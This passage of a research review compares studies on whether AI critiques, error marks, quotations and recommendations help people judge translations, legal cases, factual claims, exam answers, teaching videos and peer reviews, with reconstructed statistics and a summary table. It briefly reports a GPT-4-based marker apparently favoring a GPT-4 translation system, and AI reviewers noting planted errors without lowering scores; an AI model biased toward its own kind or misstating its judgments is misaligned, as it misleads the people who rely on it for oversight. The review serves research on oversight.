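Assisted raters did better on both measures based on error marks but worse on the one based on scores. A study that recorded only error marks would have reported that assistance clearly helped.

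If every rater who marked the damage had also given that translation a lower score, and the other raters had done so half the time by chance, the damaged translation would have scored lower in 78% of cases without assistance and in about 86% with it. The actual figures were 86% without assistance and 76% with it. Some unassisted raters must have sensed that the damaged translation was worse without marking the error, and some of those with assistance probably marked it but still didn't score the translation lower.

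The average scores suggest one reason. The machine's marks lowered the original's score by almost four points but didn't change the damaged version's score, which was already poor, so the gap between them shrank from 26.9 points to 23.2. With a smaller gap, ordinary variation in scoring will more often put the two versions in the wrong order.

Zouhar and colleagues report overall pass rates of 65% without assistance and 69% with it. These figures match the averages of the three percentages in the table. Averaging hides that the pass rate for scores was lower with assistance, and the method uses the scores to compare translation systems.

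The paper gives no margin of error for these percentages. We estimate a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 16 points for the 10-point drop, assuming about 320 checks in each condition (12 per 100 segments, with 2,691 translated segments). The true interval is wider because each rater did many of the checks. The test also used unusually crude damage that the machine's marks had left out, and raters might have scored more accurately if the machine had marked it.

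### Agreement, stability and the match with experts

Other results from the same study favor assistance. Two raters' scores agreed more closely when both had started from the machine's marks, with a correlation of 0.53 instead of 0.38. About 30% of the raters repeated their work two months later. The correlation between their old and new scores was 0.49 with assistance and 0.22 without.

Some of this agreement must come from everyone seeing the same marks. Zouhar and colleagues also attribute the higher agreement on scores to the raters' shared starting point. The evidence would be more convincing if two raters had agreed better after seeing marks from different machines.

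Assistance also made the ranking of translation systems more stable. The researchers ranked the systems on random subsets of the segments and compared each ranking with the one from all the segments. In subsets of 40 segments, the order of two systems matched the full ranking 92.4% of the time with assistance and 90.3% without. They estimate that 2,000 assisted ratings would give a ranking as reliable as 2,500 unassisted ones.

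However, each method was compared only with its own full ranking, so a method can be stable and still rank the systems wrongly. For example, a method that always preferred the longest translation would be very stable. The machine's marks alone scored 93.1% on the same measure, slightly better than the assisted raters.

The comparison with experts is better evidence of accuracy, because it uses ratings from outside the study. Other professionals had evaluated the same translations with the error-based MQM method. For individual segments, the assisted raters' scores correlated with these expert scores at 0.29, and the unassisted raters' scores at 0.24 (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones). For whole translation systems, the two correlations were similar. Assistance therefore seems to have made ordinary scores slightly more accurate, or at least no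 less accurate, even though it made raters worse at ranking the damaged translations.

The results also showed a sign of bias. The machine used GPT-4, and both it and the assisted raters ranked a translation system based on GPT-4 first. Zouhar and colleagues saw this as a weakness of their method and suggested using different models for the marks.

The later paper *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) describes the translation study as showing that assistance increases "error recall", and cites the higher number of error spans per segment as evidence. The results on planted errors are much better evidence for this claim, but only for one crude kind of error.

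The same paper gives a reason for caution about machine marks. In a 2025 competition, the best automatic systems had F1 scores of 9% to 13% for marking the right characters, compared with 47% for human annotators. F1 combines precision and recall, so these systems must have missed many errors, marked a lot of correct text, or both.

In the earlier example from Riley and colleagues, starting from a machine's marks also improved agreement on rankings, although raters listed about as many flaws as usual.

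### Fewer reports and more real defects in court cases

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (July 2026) provides the most complete comparison. The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review debt collection cases with or without an AI assistant. Students had up to ten minutes per case to decide whether it met each of seven legal requirements, such as whether the evidence supported the date of the last payment. Each requirement a student marked as not met counts as a reported flaw. Because every student used the same checklist, it was clear whether two reports described the same flaw.

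The paper reports an overall accuracy gain of 5.3 percentage points and also gives the precision, recall and accuracy for each requirement. We used the figures for each requirement to reconstruct the approximate number of reports. Each condition had 204 case reviews with seven decisions each, for a total of 1,428 decisions.

| | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements reported as not met | 211 | 151 |
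| Correct reports | 67 | 75 |
| False reports | 144 | 76 |
| Recall (of 89 real defects) | 75% | 84% |
| Precision | 32% | 50% |
| Correct decisions | 88.4% | 93.7% |

Assisted reviewers found 12% more real flaws and made more accurate decisions, even though they reported about 28% fewer flaws in total. Counting reported flaws alone would have made the assistant look harmful.

Most of the improvement came from avoiding false reports. Assisted reviewers made about 76 fewer mistakes, with 68 fewer false reports and only 8 fewer missed defects. Six of those 8 concerned a single requirement, that the creditor must not request more money than in the original complaint. The gain in recall is therefore much less certain than the gain in precision, and the researchers warn that there were few defects to find.

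The number of reports probably fell because of how the assistant was designed. It gave a recommendation on every requirement, including those it considered met, and quoted the relevant passage. In one example, it cites the sentence in the complaint that gives the date of the last payment. A reviewer who had overlooked that sentence could read it and withdraw the objection. A critic that only lists flaws can add to a reviewer's suspicions but can't show that one is unfounded.

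Law student research assistants produced the answer key by following detailed guidelines. Three of them checked each case, and the majority decided. Before this vote, their agreement on the five requirements with any defects was moderate to substantial (kappas between 0.50 and 0.77). The AI assistant used the same breakdown of the requirements, so it may have led reviewers to interpret borderline cases as the research assistants did. This could explain part of the gain, but the unassisted students had the same checklist and 80 minutes of training.

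The assistant alone was nearly as accurate as the students who used it. Averaged over the seven requirements, it was right about 92.7% of the time, one percentage point less than those students (our calculation). The researchers did not find this difference statistically significant. The study is therefore good evidence that the assistant helped students, but only weak evidence that students using the assistant were more accurate than the assistant alone.

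### Evidence helped more than explanations

Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (October 2025) tested which kind of help makes raters more accurate. Raters decided whether a sentence written by an AI model was factually accurate, and the researchers compared their verdicts with those of high-quality human raters. The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the AI assistant had low confidence. The assistant alone was right about 60.5% of these sentences, and unassisted raters were right about 69.3%.

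Nine groups of raters saw different parts of the assistant's output. Those who saw its search results and selected quotations reached 73.3% accuracy, a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.023). Accuracy did not improve significantly with any of the other forms of help, which included explanations of whether each claim was true, the assistant's verdicts, its stated confidence, and a debate between two opposing assessments.

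The explanations are the closest of these to an ordinary critique. Raters who saw the explanations and verdicts together were right on 84% to 86% of the sentences that the assistant had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. But they did significantly worse than unassisted raters on the sentences that the assistant had judged wrongly. Because the assistant was wrong so often, the gains and losses largely canceled out.

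Quotations helped when the assistant was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. A rater can read a quotation and reach a different conclusion from the assistant's, while an explanation already includes the assistant's conclusion.

One significant result out of nine is limited evidence. If none of the nine forms of help had any effect and the tests were independent, we calculate a 37% chance that at least one result would still fall below the usual 5% threshold. A later round with the same kind of help gave a similar accuracy of 75.1%, but it had no unassisted group at the same time.

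The benefit also disappeared as raters gained experience. Unassisted raters judged 75.1% of all the sentences correctly in the first round and 82.7% in the final round. By then, search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the assistant's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made raters significantly less accurate. A critic that helps new raters may therefore make the same people less accurate a few months later, so developers should repeat such tests.

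Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested critiques more directly. Their 32 participants in China answered multiple-choice exam questions that were too hard for most of them. In one stage, they read two AI answers to a question and chose the option they thought was correct. In the next, they also read two AI critiques comparing those answers. A further stage added critiques of the critiques. Participants' accuracy in three of the comparisons was as follows.

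| Exam and AI model | AI answers only | With critiques | With critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |

Accuracy was higher with critiques in all three rows, which Wen and colleagues consider promising. But the percentages are consistent with 64 judgments per cell, in which case the gains would be only two, one and five more correct choices. We calculate a 95% interval of about −9 to +25 percentage points for even the largest gain. Accuracy fell in all three rows when participants got another layer of critiques. The study did not count the flaws participants noticed, so it can't show whether the critiques worked by revealing errors.

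The quality of people's decisions can also differ from the quality of the reasons they list. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people to report illegal social media posts, choose the German law that each post violated and explain their choice. One group worked without AI, another saw a single suggested law with a short justification, and a third saw arguments for and against several laws. The researchers deliberately made some of the AI's output wrong.

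In a study by Sekwenz and colleagues, people who saw arguments for and against several laws chose more accurately when the AI was wrong than people who saw one suggestion. The single suggestion sped up decisions when it was right, but it did not improve people's written explanations and sometimes made them worse than those of people working alone. The researchers would have missed part of the effect if they had measured only the choices or only the explanations.

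### Noticing an error without changing the rating

In *EduPanel* (July 2026), twelve experts rated twelve teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects of quality. They then saw the AI's ratings and explanations and could revise their own. The researchers had replaced 26 of the AI's ratings with clearly wrong ones. The experts caught 44% of these errors but revised few of their own ratings.

The experts noticed large errors more often than small ones, detecting 29% of planted ratings that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. When experts revised a rating after seeing a planted error, 17% of the revisions moved away from the correct rating and toward the wrong one. So the experts' reluctance to change their ratings also protected them from bad advice.

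On the items without planted errors, the experts' ratings became more accurate. Their average distance from the reference rating fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points, and agreement among the experts (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.38 to 0.50. Eight of the twelve experts improved.

The AI may not have caused all of this improvement. The researcher who set the reference ratings had read the AI's comments, which could have shifted those ratings toward the AI's assessments. When the reference was based only on the experts' first ratings, the improvement was smaller, between 0.05 and 0.10 points. The study also had no group that revised its ratings without AI, and the experiment in which translators reviewed their own marks suggests that a second look can help by itself.

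AI reviewers show an even wider gap between noticing errors and lowering a score. *PaperAnchor* (2026) planted five wrong numbers in scientific papers and had three AI models review them. The models quoted the wrong numbers in their reviews but lowered their scores by less than 3.5 points out of 100. *PaperAnchor* suggests that a model reviewing one paper has no correct copy to compare it with, so its score doesn't reflect the errors it points out. People may behave differently, but anyone who uses an AI model's score to check a paper should read the comments too.

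Human reviewers' comments can also be a poor guide to their scores. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, an AI system estimated the ratings of a conference submission from the text of its four original reviews. Its estimates were 6, 8, 6 and 8, but the reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. Either the AI read the reviews too generously, or the harshest reviewer's written objections did not explain a rating of 3.

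### Larger experiments in peer review

Peer review at AI conferences provides much larger samples, but no correct answers to check the judgments against. In the experiment described in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), an AI system commented on more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews for the ICLR 2025 conference. Reviewers could revise their text or ignore the comments. According to *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), 27% of the reviewers who got feedback updated their reviews. The updated reviews were 80 words longer, and human judges found them more informative. This shows that the feedback improved the text of the reviews, but it doesn't show that the reviewers rated the papers more accurately.

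*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* also cites an analysis of ICLR reviews in which reviewers appeared to have used AI on their own. These reviews gave scores about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same papers, whereas AI help lowered the ratings in the summary and translation studies. A critic that lists flaws draws attention to what is wrong, while a whole review drafted by a chatbot may be too favorable. Nobody knows which scores the papers deserved, so neither higher nor lower scores can be counted as an improvement.

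A newer experiment has the same limitation. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that the ICML 2026 conference randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers to a stricter or a more permissive policy on AI use. Its main outcomes are paper decisions and scores, reviewers' confidence, review length, and quality ratings by supervising senior reviewers. Random assignment can show whether the policy changed any of these, but not whether the conference accepted better papers. Researchers could find out more by adding papers with known errors, as the translation study did with damaged sentences.

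### The studies side by side

The table leaves out the peer review experiments and the tests of AI reviewers because they did not measure the accuracy of people's judgments. We reconstructed the figures for reported defects in the court study.

| Study | What was counted | Change in flaws found | Change in judgment | Source of ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues, summaries | Model-written answers with a reported flaw | 54% to 78% | Average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7 | None |
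| Saunders and colleagues, comparisons | Choices between answers | Not reported | Significant gain from human-written critiques, gain within noise from model-written ones | Groups of five unassisted raters |
| McAleese and colleagues, contest programs | Choices between two programs | Not reported | No significant gain | Test suite |
| Zouhar and colleagues, all translations | Error spans per segment | 0.45 to 1.63 | Average score fell from 81.8 to 76.7, correlation with experts rose from 0.24 to 0.29 | Earlier ratings by professionals |
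| Zouhar and colleagues, damaged translations | Planted errors marked | 56% to 71% | Correct order of scores fell from 86% to 76% | Damage added by the researchers |
| Riley and colleagues, machine's marks revised | Error spans | About 0.9 to 1.0 times a first pass | Ranking agreement rose from 0.53 to 0.55 and from 0.58 to 0.63 | Another rater's revised marks |
| *Human-AI Complementarity* | Verdicts on sentences | Not reported separately | 69.3% to 73.3% with search results and quotations, no significant gain from other help | High-quality human raters |
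| Wen and colleagues | Answers to exam questions | Not reported | Gains of 2 to 8 points, within noise | Official answers |
| *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* | Legal requirements reported as not met | All reports fell from 211 to 151, correct ones rose from 67 to 75 | Accuracy rose by 5.3 points | Majority of three annotators |
| *EduPanel* | Planted errors in the AI's ratings | 44% caught, no unassisted comparison | Average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 on other items | One researcher who had read the AI's comments |
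| Sekwenz and colleagues | Choice of law and quality of the explanation | Flaws not counted, explanations no better with a single suggestion | Arguments for and against beat a single suggestion when the AI was wrong | Correct law for each test post |
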